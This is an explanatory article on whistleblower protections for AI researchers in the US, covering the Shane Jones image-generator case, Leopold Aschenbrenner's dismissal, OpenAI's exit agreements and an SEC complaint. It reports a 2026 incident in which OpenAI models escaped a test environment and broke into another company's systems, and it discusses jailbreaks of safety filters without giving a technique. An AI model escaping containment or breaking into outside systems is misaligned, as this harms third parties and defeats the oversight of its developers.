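# Whistleblower protections for AI researchers who report security vulnerabilities to policymakers

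## What counts as a security flaw in AI, and why reporting one can cost a job

Whistleblower protections are laws that forbid employers from punishing people who report wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to someone able to act on it. In the United States, lawmakers have mostly written them one industry at a time, for banks, airlines, nuclear plants and government offices, and they were late to cover artificial intelligence. The people who build and test AI systems are often the first to see that a model could be stolen, be misused or escape its containment. Some have reported what they saw to senators and regulators. Whether the law protected them depended on what they reported, whom they told and whom they worked for.

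### Three kinds of flaw

A trained AI model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Failing to protect them is the AI security flaw most like an ordinary corporate security lapse. William Saunders, who worked for three years as an engineer at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described such a failure to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. He said in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and taken the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4, though he did not allege that anyone had.

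Lawmakers care about this mainly because of foreign theft. In April 2026 the full Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on China's theft of American innovation. One witness was Toner (2026), an AI policy specialist and former OpenAI board member, whose *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* drew on her work at Georgetown University. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, lists insider-threat detection and access controls among the measures that leading developers may or may not have in place. An employee would know whether a company has them, but outsiders can see very little of how well it guards its model weights.

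A weakness in a product's safety filters is a different problem. Engineers call it a jailbreak when a determined user gets a chatbot to give instructions its filters should block, such as how to make a weapon. Nobody has stolen anything and the company's servers are intact, so a security team may not consider it part of its job. Policymakers have a reason to hear about it that the company lacks, because a jailbreak of one language model often works on many others, as Bommasani and colleagues point out. If a developer quietly fixes only its own product, its competitors' customers remain exposed.

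Security flaws also include failures, during testing, to contain or monitor AI agents, which are models that act on computers by themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed internal test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) describes the event. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) demanded a list of every such incident at OpenAI. The senator cited *Time*, which had quoted an OpenAI staff member as saying that related incidents had "been happening for a while" internally. If so, the public had learned of one event in a series, and only staff could have told lawmakers about the rest. Senator Mark Warner spoke with OpenAI employees after the July disclosure,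 according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, a news report on Representative Lieu's website. The same report describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security step in when a model takes risky actions its developer did not intend.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill now before Congress, uses "AI security vulnerability" for lapses that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. Unguarded weights fit that description, but a jailbreak or a containment failure would usually have to qualify under another heading.

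### Employment at will, and the exceptions

An engineer who reports any of these flaws starts from a weak position. In every US state except Montana, employment is "at will", which means that either side may end it at any time, for any legal reason or none. *Section 2922* of the California Labor Code (2024) sets out this rule for California, home to many of the leading AI companies. USAGov's *Termination guidance for employers* lists retaliation for reporting illegal or unsafe workplace practices among the illegal reasons for firing someone, and a reader could take this for general protection.

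State protection for whistleblowers is patchy. Courts in most states recognise an exception to at-will employment for dismissals that violate public policy, but according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, the majority accept only policy found in a constitution or statute. By its count, now some years old, about seventeen states had a general law protecting private-sector employees who report an employer's wrongdoing. Private-sector employees in other states must find a specific statute that covers their case. Government employees generally have stronger protection, but that helps little in AI because private companies build most of the large models.

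Whistleblower statutes differ a good deal, but a lawyer reading one looks for the same five things:

- Who has protection. Employees nearly always do. Contractors, former staff and outside testers may not.
- What they may report. Many statutes cover only violations of law, and some add serious dangers to health or safety.
- To whom. A regulator usually counts. A manager, a member of Congress or a journalist may or may not.
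- What each side must prove, and how firmly.
- What the winner gets. The usual remedies are the old job, back pay or damages. A few programmes also pay for information, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, gives tipsters 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty.

OSHA, the US Labor Department's workplace safety agency, tells its investigators to look for four elements of proof: the employee did something the statute protects, the employer knew about it, the employer then acted against the employee, and the employer's action was linked to what the employee did.

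Most modern statutes protect people who reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong. The anti-retaliation clause in the bill before the U.S. Congress, for example, covers information about conduct that the person "reasonably believes" to be a vulnerability or violation. An engineer who reports that anyone on the company network can copy a model's weights keeps her protection even if she later learns of a second safeguard she had no way of seeing. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the bill's requirement as good faith, but the wording requires slightly more, because a sincere fear with no basis is in good faith but still unreasonable.

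### The contributing-factor test

Employers seldom write down that they dismissed someone for talking to a regulator, so several federal statutes split the burden of proof. The employee has to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision, on the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. The employer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have made the same decision without the report.

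Suppose an engineer tells a regulator in March that several hundred colleagues can copy her company's model weights without being noticed. In April the company cuts ten people from her team of sixty, including her. She produces a message in which the manager who drew up the list of cuts complains about her report. The message and the timing would probably get her through the first stage of her case. The company could still win with performance scores from January that already placed her in the bottom ten. But if its only evidence is a ranking made in April, and the judge thinks it only slightly more likely than not that she would have been cut anyway, she wins.

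The leading case comes from finance. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that two traders were pressing him to slant his reports, and UBS dismissed him about a month after his second complaint. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud, and won $903,300 at trial. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury had not been required to find that UBS meant to retaliate. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling, holding that an employee does not have to prove that the employer bore them ill will.

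Murray's victory did not last. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the dismissal. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit rejected that wording over one judge's dissent, holding that a report must actually help cause the dismissal. The majority gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before it dismisses a whistleblower. The report then affects how the dismissal happens but is no part of the reason for it. Other appeals courts have used the looser phrase, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, though the Second Circuit observed that none of them had been deciding what to tell a jury. On 24 November 2025, the Supreme Court declined to settle the matter, according to SCOTUSblog's docket for *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). An AI engineer's chances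 of winning may therefore depend a little on where she sues.

### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower statutes protect only the kinds of reports they cover, and AI safety concerns fit those categories badly. Bommasani and colleagues note that existing protections across many sectors centre on violations of law, while a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. After the July 2026 incident, for example, safety experts told Fortune that the models involved may have crossed into a risk category at which OpenAI was supposed to pause development under its internal policy. An employee who reported a failure to pause would be reporting a breach of company policy, and a statute limited to illegal conduct may not protect her unless some other law makes that policy binding.

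Current and former staff of AI companies made the same complaint in June 2024 in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary protections were insufficient because many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated". Saunders signed the letter.

Some statutes do cover reports of danger itself. Since 2013 a federal law has protected government contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper on how a government-led project to build very advanced AI might be run safely, doubts that this would help AI workers much. Experts disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are and when they might come, so a worker would struggle to prove that the danger was specific. The paper cites a proposal to protect anyone who makes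 a disclosure they reasonably believe would reduce the probability of a catastrophe.

That would cover more people, and perhaps too many. Safety teams argue about risk all the time, and under a loose enough standard a manager could face a lawsuit for reassigning anyone who had lost an argument. How much this matters depends on how strictly courts read "reasonably". A court can examine an engineer's access logs showing who could copy the weights, but it would find a general unease about the next model much harder to assess.

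### Why employers punish reports, and their defence

The most obvious motive for retaliation is fear of delay. Saunders told the senators that the whole industry has incentives to put rapid development first, and a security warning can now stop a product outright. According to Fortune's *OpenAI president says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face indicative of the times we are in* (2026), the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable model off the market for most of June 2026 over security concerns, and OpenAI had to work closely with the government before it could release GPT-5.6 in July. Whatever prompted the government in those cases, a manager with a launch date can see that an employee's call to Washington might set the company back weeks against its rivals.

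Companies also have a reasonable defence. The details of how a model works are trade secrets, and stealing them is a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. An employer that finds an internal document on an employee's personal account does not know at first whether the employee meant to send it to a Senate office or a competitor. A written account of how to steal a model's weights is also useful to a thief. Bommasani and colleagues, who favour openness, accept that people should disclose the details of a concrete vulnerability carefully and give advance notice to those who can fix it. The signatories of the open letter also agreed that people who report problems should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

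The defence is good against posting an unrepaired flaw on the internet, but rather weak against a confidential report to an official, who is not a rival and can keep the document confidential. However, one email may be both a warning and a breach of the company's rules on documents, and the employer will say it punished the breach. In a contributing-factor case, the employer makes this argument at the second stage, where it has to show that it would have dismissed anyone who sent that file outside the company.

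### What the researcher stands to lose

Part of an AI researcher's pay comes as equity, and losing it can hurt more than losing the salary. A researcher on an employer-sponsored work visa such as the H-1B generally has at most 60 days after a dismissal to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. The field is also small. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) describes it as relatively tight-knit and predicts serious social consequences for people who report. It also mentions Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which gives some idea of how much money a researcher with a reputation as a troublemaker could lose.

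Confidentiality contracts also restrict employees, and some have signed agreements on leaving not to criticise the company. Few people in technology have tested confidentiality contracts. Christopher Wylie, who exposed the harvesting of Facebook profiles by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, was one of the first to risk liability for breaking his, according to Katyal's 2019 law review article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

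Federal law has protected people in any industry from some trade-secret claims since May 2016. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), a person is immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed in court under seal. It protects contractors and consultants as well as employees, and employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that leaves the notice out can still sue, but it cannot recover exemplary damages or attorney's fees from that employee.

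The words "suspected violation of law" matter most for AI researchers. An engineer who believes her company has misled its investors about security could take the evidence to the SEC under this section, but one who believes only that the company is being reckless, and can name no law it has broken, is not covered. The word "solely" could also cause trouble for someone who was briefing a reporter at the same time. The section does not limit "official" to regulators, so a senator's office seems to qualify, though the term is not defined. The immunity covers only liability under trade-secret law, and it does not excuse accessing files without authorisation or give fired researchers their jobs back.

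### How often employers retaliate

Nobody has good figures for AI. The closest substitute is a study by Beri and Baker, of the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, who wanted to advise governments on an AI whistleblower office. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that supports whistleblowers. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries, and 73 percent are American. Beri and Baker spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, press reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields.

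Between 57 and 67 percent of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Seventeen certainly did, and the total reaches 20 if every unclear case counts. Harassment was the most common form, at 27 to 37 percent, followed by unjust dismissal at 20 to 30 percent. Four people received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent, while 17 to 30 percent came out better off. Half had first raised the matter inside their organisation, and by their last report at least 83 percent had gone outside it.

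Fear of retaliation weighed on 43 to 83 percent of the sample. Everyone in it spoke up, so this is the share who were afraid but reported anyway, not the share whom fear kept silent. The range is wide because in 12 of the 30 cases the authors could not tell whether fear was a factor.

Beri and Baker acknowledge most of the study's limits. They had no cases in which a person saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, and none in which a report led nowhere, so the data cannot show that protection would bring more people forward. The lists favour famous cases, which probably explains why only four people sought anonymity. This may well inflate the retaliation rate too, since cases in which an employer thanked the whistleblower and fixed the problem rarely make the news. Even if the sample of thirty were drawn fairly from all whistleblowers, it is small enough that the true rate of retaliation could be anywhere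 between roughly 40 and 80 percent. The sample also ends in 2020, before the dispute over AI began in earnest. Beri and Baker's expectation that AI companies have more reason than most to retaliate is based on the stakes involved, not on any AI cases.

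## The Microsoft engineer who wrote to senators about an image generator

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, warned members of Congress, a state attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission about an AI product, and kept his job. Much of what the public knows about the case comes from his own letters. On 6 March 2024 he sent Microsoft's board a letter, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), with his earlier letters attached. Microsoft disputed some of his findings, but its statements to reporters did not address his claim that its lawyers had made him delete a post.

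### A closed ticket and a deleted post

Jones did not work on image generation, but he tested AI products for weaknesses in his spare time. Around the end of November 2023 he was testing DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model that turns written descriptions into pictures. OpenAI offered the model through ChatGPT, and Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, used it in tools including Microsoft Designer and Copilot Designer. Both companies added filters meant to block violent and sexual images, and Jones found a way past some of them.

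On 1 December Jones told his managers, who sent him to Microsoft's internal system for reporting security incidents. The security staff closed the case the same day. In a reply that Jones later gave to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, they said that they monitored the company's network and user accounts, that his report did not seem to affect either, and that he might try OpenAI's website. The answer was reasonable for a team that protects a network, but nobody at Microsoft had taken responsibility for a weakness in a model that Microsoft's own products used.

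Jones sent the details to OpenAI through its website on 9 December and heard nothing. On 14 December he posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, urging the directors to suspend DALL-E 3 until they could review it. He wrote that the flaw was still there that morning but did not explain how to exploit it. He also said the opinions were his own and not Microsoft's.

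Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board at the time, so Jones told his managers about the letter. Soon afterwards, he says, his manager told him that the legal department demanded he delete it immediately and would email its reasons. He deleted it, and says he asked for the reasons repeatedly over the following month but never got them.

A company may reasonably object when an employee publicizes an unrepaired flaw in a partner's product, even without explaining how to exploit it. But Jones had addressed his letter to the people who could order a repair, and he went public only after Microsoft's security desk had sent him elsewhere. He later asked Microsoft's board to investigate whether its lawyers, to protect the company's commercial interests, had interfered with OpenAI's directors, whose charter commits them to put humanity first. He had no proof that this was the lawyers' motive.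 Microsoft said one of its senior product leaders had passed his feedback to OpenAI, but did not say whether this included the open letter.

### The letter to Congress, and the denials

In late January 2024, fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media. The news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group whose members commonly used Microsoft Designer. On 30 January, Jones wrote to four officials from Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters: Senators Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, Representative Adam Smith and Attorney General Bob Ferguson. He told them that the images were the kind of abuse he had been worried about, though he did not claim that anyone had used his technique to make them. He asked the officials to look into the risks of image generators and how companies manage those risks. He also wanted the government to set up a system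 that would let employees report AI risks without fear of retaliation.

Microsoft said it had investigated Jones's report and found that his methods "did not bypass our safety filters" on any of its image tools. OpenAI said it had investigated as soon as it received his report and reached the same conclusion about its own safety systems. Microsoft also said it had recommended its internal reporting channels to him so that it could test his concerns before he made them public. Jones responded by giving GeekWire the message that had closed his ticket.

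Outsiders cannot settle this, because the companies did not describe their tests and Jones, sensibly, did not publish the technique. OpenAI's denial counts more against him than Microsoft's, because he wrote in his open letter that the flaw was in OpenAI's deployment of the model. Microsoft put its own filters around the same model, so the technique could have worked on OpenAI's product and failed on Microsoft's. OpenAI's denial contradicts him directly, unless the company had fixed the flaw before its test.

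### A different complaint in March

By the time Jones wrote to the FTC, his main complaint had changed. Further testing had convinced him that Copilot Designer produced harmful images for people who were not trying to bypass its safeguards. For example, a request for a picture of a car accident sometimes returned a woman in her underwear. On 14 February he described this in a post on an internal forum for senior leaders, which he says received more than 70,000 views. That month he also met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cantwell then chaired, and gave them documents.

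On 6 March he wrote to Lina Khan, the FTC's chair, and to the Microsoft board committee on social and public policy. (TechTarget dates the letters a day earlier.) He said that he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer. When it refused, he had suggested that it warn users and change the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to 17 and over, but it had done neither. He wanted the FTC to help parents and teachers understand the risks, and did not ask it for a penalty. He also posted the letter on LinkedIn, as Duffy reported in *Microsoft employee*.

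He had better evidence for this complaint than for the first. He sent the board a link to more than 200 images and quoted OpenAI's October 2023 technical description of DALL-E 3, in which OpenAI acknowledged that harmless requests occasionally produced racy pictures, especially of women. That passage shows that OpenAI knew of the problem before launch, but it described an early version of the model and does not prove that the released product had the same fault. Jones acknowledged to O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, that many of the problems in Copilot Designer "are already addressed with ChatGPT's own safeguards".

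Microsoft gave its fullest reply in TechTarget's *Microsoft whistleblower, OpenAI, the NYT, and ethical AI*. The company said it had dedicated teams for this kind of testing and Jones was not on any of them. It had arranged meetings for him with product leaders and responsible-AI staff, and had encouraged him to create an anonymous ID so that the product team could trace his prompts and reproduce the results, which he agreed to share. Jones's own letter confirms that he met senior managers responsible for the product, so it would be unfair to say Microsoft ignored him.

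He told the board that the Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that went to five employees, that people who wrote to it got no tracking number, and that he knew of no deadline for a reply. A senior leader on Copilot Designer had told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product team. Microsoft described its internal channels as robust, but did not address any of these points in its statement to reporters.

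Mark Beccue, an industry analyst, was sceptical for another reason. He told TechTarget that Microsoft's tool had been available for some time and nobody else was reporting the problem, whereas many people had noticed the faults in Google's Gemini image generator within days. But according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), an artist named Josh McDuffie had shown in late December that people could use Copilot Designer to make gruesome pictures of politicians. He too said he had been reporting the problem to Microsoft for weeks without an answer. McDuffie was deliberately evading the filters, though, so his work supports Jones's first complaint better than his second.

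### What changed, and what officials did

By 8 March, within two days of the March letters, Microsoft had changed Copilot Designer to block several of the phrases that Jones had reported, including two about abortion, and to refuse to draw children with assault rifles. The tool also warned users that they could lose access for repeated violations. Requests for car accidents still produced violent scenes, and the tool still drew Disney characters. The Decoder took this account from the broadcaster CNBC, which had broken the story of the letters. Microsoft told CNBC that it adjusts its filters continually, but CNBC's story is a likely reason for the changes, since Microsoft blocked phrases named in it two days later. Nobody can tell whether the FTC letter would have had the same effect without the press.

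Microsoft had also strengthened its safety systems in January after the Taylor Swift images, calling this a precaution, but it never withdrew the product. Jones contrasted this with Google, which had suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people soon after users complained about historically inaccurate ones.

Officials did much less, at least in public. *Whistleblowers call out AI's flaws* (Axios, 2024) reports that FTC spokesman Douglas Farrar confirmed the agency had received the letter but declined to comment on it. The meeting with Senate staff is the only known response from Congress. Neither the FTC, the Commerce Committee, nor Washington's attorney general is known to have opened an investigation into his complaint, though staff may have used his documents privately.

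Jones still works at Microsoft as a principal software engineering manager, according to *Shane Jones*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which advises insiders at AI companies. AIWI last updated its overview of such cases in March 2026. The overview relied on public sources, and AIWI did not contact the companies. AIWI's newsletter credits Jones with obtaining "a public acknowledgement from OpenAI", but OpenAI publicly responded in January 2024 by denying that his technique worked.

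In his letters, Jones accused Microsoft of trying to silence him. He did not say that the company had dismissed, demoted or disciplined him, or that his manager had threatened him with any of these. An order from the legal department to delete a post puts pressure on an employee, who might well see it as a threat, but a court would probably want evidence of further harm before calling it retaliation.

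### The law behind a letter to Congress

Jones told GeekWire in January 2024 that he considered himself a whistleblower and would seek legal protection as one if he needed it. If Microsoft had fired him for the letter to Congress, he would have had trouble finding a statute that clearly applied. The First Amendment protects the right to petition Congress, but it restrains the government, not private employers. No general federal law extends that protection to private employees, and Jones had not named any law that Microsoft had broken.

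Several federal laws come close:

- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which Murray sued UBS, covers Microsoft's employees and protects reports to members of Congress. But the report must concern certain kinds of fraud or a breach of SEC rules, and Jones had written about unsafe pictures and poor governance.
- The law for employees of federal contractors also protects reports to members of Congress, and Microsoft is a large contractor. Its wording does not say that the danger an employee reports must arise from a government contract. This was probably his best federal argument. However, employees must take their complaints to the inspector general of the agency involved, which suggests that Congress had contract work in mind, and Microsoft would have denied that offensive pictures were a specific danger.
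- The FTC Act forbids deceptive marketing, which is close to what Jones described in March when he wrote that Microsoft was selling a product with known risks as safe for everyone. It has no clause protecting employees who report it.
- The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 protects employees of manufacturers and retailers who report to the federal government or a state attorney general. Their reports must concern rules that the Consumer Product Safety Commission enforces, and the commission had none for image generators.

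Washington State offered a little more protection. Its whistleblower statutes cover state and local government employees, so a Microsoft engineer would have had to rely on the exception to at-will employment for dismissals that violate public policy, which the state's Supreme Court recognised in *Thompson v. St. Regis Paper Co.* (1984). In *Dicomes v. State* (1989), the court said that judges in whistleblower cases should consider whether the employer's conduct violated "either the letter or policy of the law", how serious the wrongdoing was, and whether the employee reported it in a reasonable way.

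Jones would have done well on the last point because he had gone to his managers, the security desk and OpenAI before he wrote to anyone in government. For the first, he could have cited the state's Consumer Protection Act, which bans deceptive business practices, and argued that Microsoft had violated the Act's policy by keeping known risks from customers. That argument would have been harder to make from the January letter alone, which was mostly about public safety and his being silenced and hardly mentioned marketing.

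The claim also covers only dismissal. In *White v. State* (1997), the same court refused to extend it to an employee who said her employer had transferred her as punishment. An engineer in Jones's position who was moved to a worse job or ordered to delete a post would therefore have had no claim of this kind, unless conditions became so bad that a court treated resigning as a dismissal. Washington's Silenced No More Act of 2022 forbids lesser forms of retaliation against people who discuss certain misconduct, but it concerns conduct in the workplace or between employer and employee, such as harassment and unpaid wages, and is a poor fit for concerns about the safety of a product sold to the public.

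None of these laws would have helped Jones with OpenAI, because he was only an outside tester. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators introduced in May 2025, would protect a report like his to Congress only if he reasonably believed that the failing filters broke a federal law or posed a substantial and specific danger.

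## OpenAI in 2024: a security memo, a dismissal and the exit agreements

Jones could test OpenAI's image model only from the outside, but by the time he wrote to Congress, some of OpenAI's own staff believed that its most valuable secrets were easy to steal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, raised this concern with the board of directors, and OpenAI later dismissed him. William Saunders resigned and told the Senate about it. Between Aschenbrenner's dismissal and Saunders's testimony, the contracts that OpenAI gave departing staff became public and led to a complaint to the SEC.

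### A memo about foreign spies

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 as an early member of its superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Most of the public evidence about his case comes from his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published in June 2024.

He told Patel that he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or the key ideas behind its models. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of company leaders, who mostly found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. Within days, he says, he learned that company leaders were very unhappy, apparently because the board had begun pressing them about security. Human resources gave him an official warning, and he says its representative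 told him it was racist to worry about Chinese Communist Party espionage.

Aschenbrenner did not say which incident he meant. The theft at OpenAI that the *New York Times* revealed in July 2024 happened too early to fit his story. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the *Times* article, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging early in 2023 and copied details of its technology from a staff forum, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff about the hack in April 2023, before Aschenbrenner's team existed, and a spokesperson quoted by CryptoSlate said the company had dealt with it and informed the board before he joined.

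OpenAI's executives told employees about the hack at a company meeting but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. If they were wrong about him, officials could have learned of the hack only from someone who had been at that meeting.

### Two accounts of the dismissal

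In April 2024 Woo and Palazzolo of the technology news site The Information first reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. They could not establish what either man had leaked.

Aschenbrenner says the material in question was a document of his own ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI roughly as capable as people. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comment after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He didn't consider this secret because OpenAI had publicly announced a four-year planning horizon for his team. He also says staff often showed safety ideas to outsiders.

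The company found the document by searching his files. Before that, a lawyer had questioned him about his views on AGI security, whether the government should be involved, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming because he had not at first remembered whom he had sent the document to, and objected that he had told someone at a think tank that he expected AGI to become a government project.

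Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about whether the memo led to his firing. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that "the reason this is a firing and not a warning" was the warning he already had for sending the memo to the board. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the *Times* that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that this "did not lead to his separation". Office politics may also have contributed. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Aschenbrenner had also declined to sign the staff letter calling on the board to resign. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *OpenAI #8*, warned readers that they had only Aschenbrenner's side, but noted that OpenAI had not responded to it more than a week later.

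The two statements may be compatible. A company could warn an employee for going to the board, count that warning against him when it found a second offence, and still maintain that his views on security played no part in the dismissal. Under a contributing-factor test, an employee who proved that the warning had counted against him would pass the first stage, because the memo would have turned a warning into a dismissal. OpenAI would then have had to prove that it would have dismissed anyone who sent out such a document. Izmailov's dismissal might have supported this defence, depending on what he had done, while evidence that colleagues had shared similar documents without punishment would have weakened it.

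Aschenbrenner would probably not have got that far. California's general whistleblower statute protects some reports made inside a company, but only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that they reveal a violation of law. Aschenbrenner had complained of poor security, which is not illegal in itself. California also had no law specifically for AI workers at the time, though it did by October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

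He does not seem to have sued. He told Patel that OpenAI had no obligation to keep him, and that he would have understood if it had simply said they no longer agreed. Two months after his dismissal he published a widely read essay on the future of AI, which he turned into the investment thesis for a hedge fund, according to Fortune (2025).

### The price of leaving

Aschenbrenner left just before his first equity would have vested, or become his to keep. He says OpenAI still offered him the equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed an exit agreement, and he refused.

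*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), a Vox article from May 2024, described the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. The agreement forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. It also forbade them to acknowledge that the agreement existed, so people who had signed could not warn colleagues about it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

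Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on AI governance, left in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement, although he stood to lose equity worth nearly $2 million. He was therefore free to discuss the agreement and his reasons for leaving. He told Piper that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and in its ability to handle AGI responsibly. The remark circulated widely in online discussions such as *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*.

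Altman responded the day after Piper's article appeared. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said he had not known about it and should have.

Vox then published some of the papers. In two cases, departing employees had seven days to sign before the exit documents expired, or risk losing a large sum. Other documents gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company through which staff held their equity, and those papers allowed OpenAI to cancel it. Gizmodo took the documents as a sign that Altman had known after all, but a chief executive can sign long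 corporate papers without reading every clause. Still, his assurance that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity does not answer the complaint, because a threat can get people to sign without being carried out.

OpenAI backed down within days. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where those terms were mutual. They still had to keep its confidential information secret. OpenAI made these changes voluntarily, and the law had not changed for staff at other AI companies.

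### The right to warn

Kokotajlo and Saunders were among the 13 people who signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
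- To set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with the right expertise.
- To let staff raise these concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to share that information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They wrote that current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account until governments oversee them effectively.

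Their complaint that whistleblower law focuses on illegal conduct, and so misses many dangers, came up again at a Senate hearing in September. Toner told the senators that a worried employee would have to guess whether a problem was "enough of a financial issue" for the SEC to protect her (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Senator Blumenthal agreed that failing to build safety features into a product might be unethical and harmful but not illegal, and so might not be covered under a strict reading of the law.

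Companies had most reason to resist the fourth request. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel, once one existed, but did not say who would decide whether it was adequate or had failed. An engineer who disliked the board's answer might well conclude that the channel had failed, and publish. A regulator with the expertise to judge her report would reduce this problem by giving her somewhere else to go before the newspapers. OpenAI pointed out that it already had an anonymous hotline for staff, but the signatories were not asking for a line run by the company.

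### The complaint to the SEC

One or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC in June 2024, arguing that the company's contracts were already illegal. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes the follow-up letter their lawyers sent to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. The letter became public when Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave it to the Washington Post.

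The complaint relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17 (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). Under the rule, no person may "take any action to impede" someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement for that purpose. The main exception is for information covered by a lawyer's duties to a client.

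Rule 21F-17 applies to any "person", so it covered OpenAI even though the company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. The National Law Review notes that a federal court in New York rejected the argument that the SEC had exceeded its authority by writing the rule so broadly. OpenAI's defence that it had never taken anyone's equity would not have helped much. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Rule 21F-17 Violations* recounts the first case under the rule, in 2015, in which the engineering contractor KBR paid a $130,000 penalty over a confidentiality statement. The SEC imposed the penalty even though it knew of no employee whom the statement had silenced and KBR agreed to change the wording.

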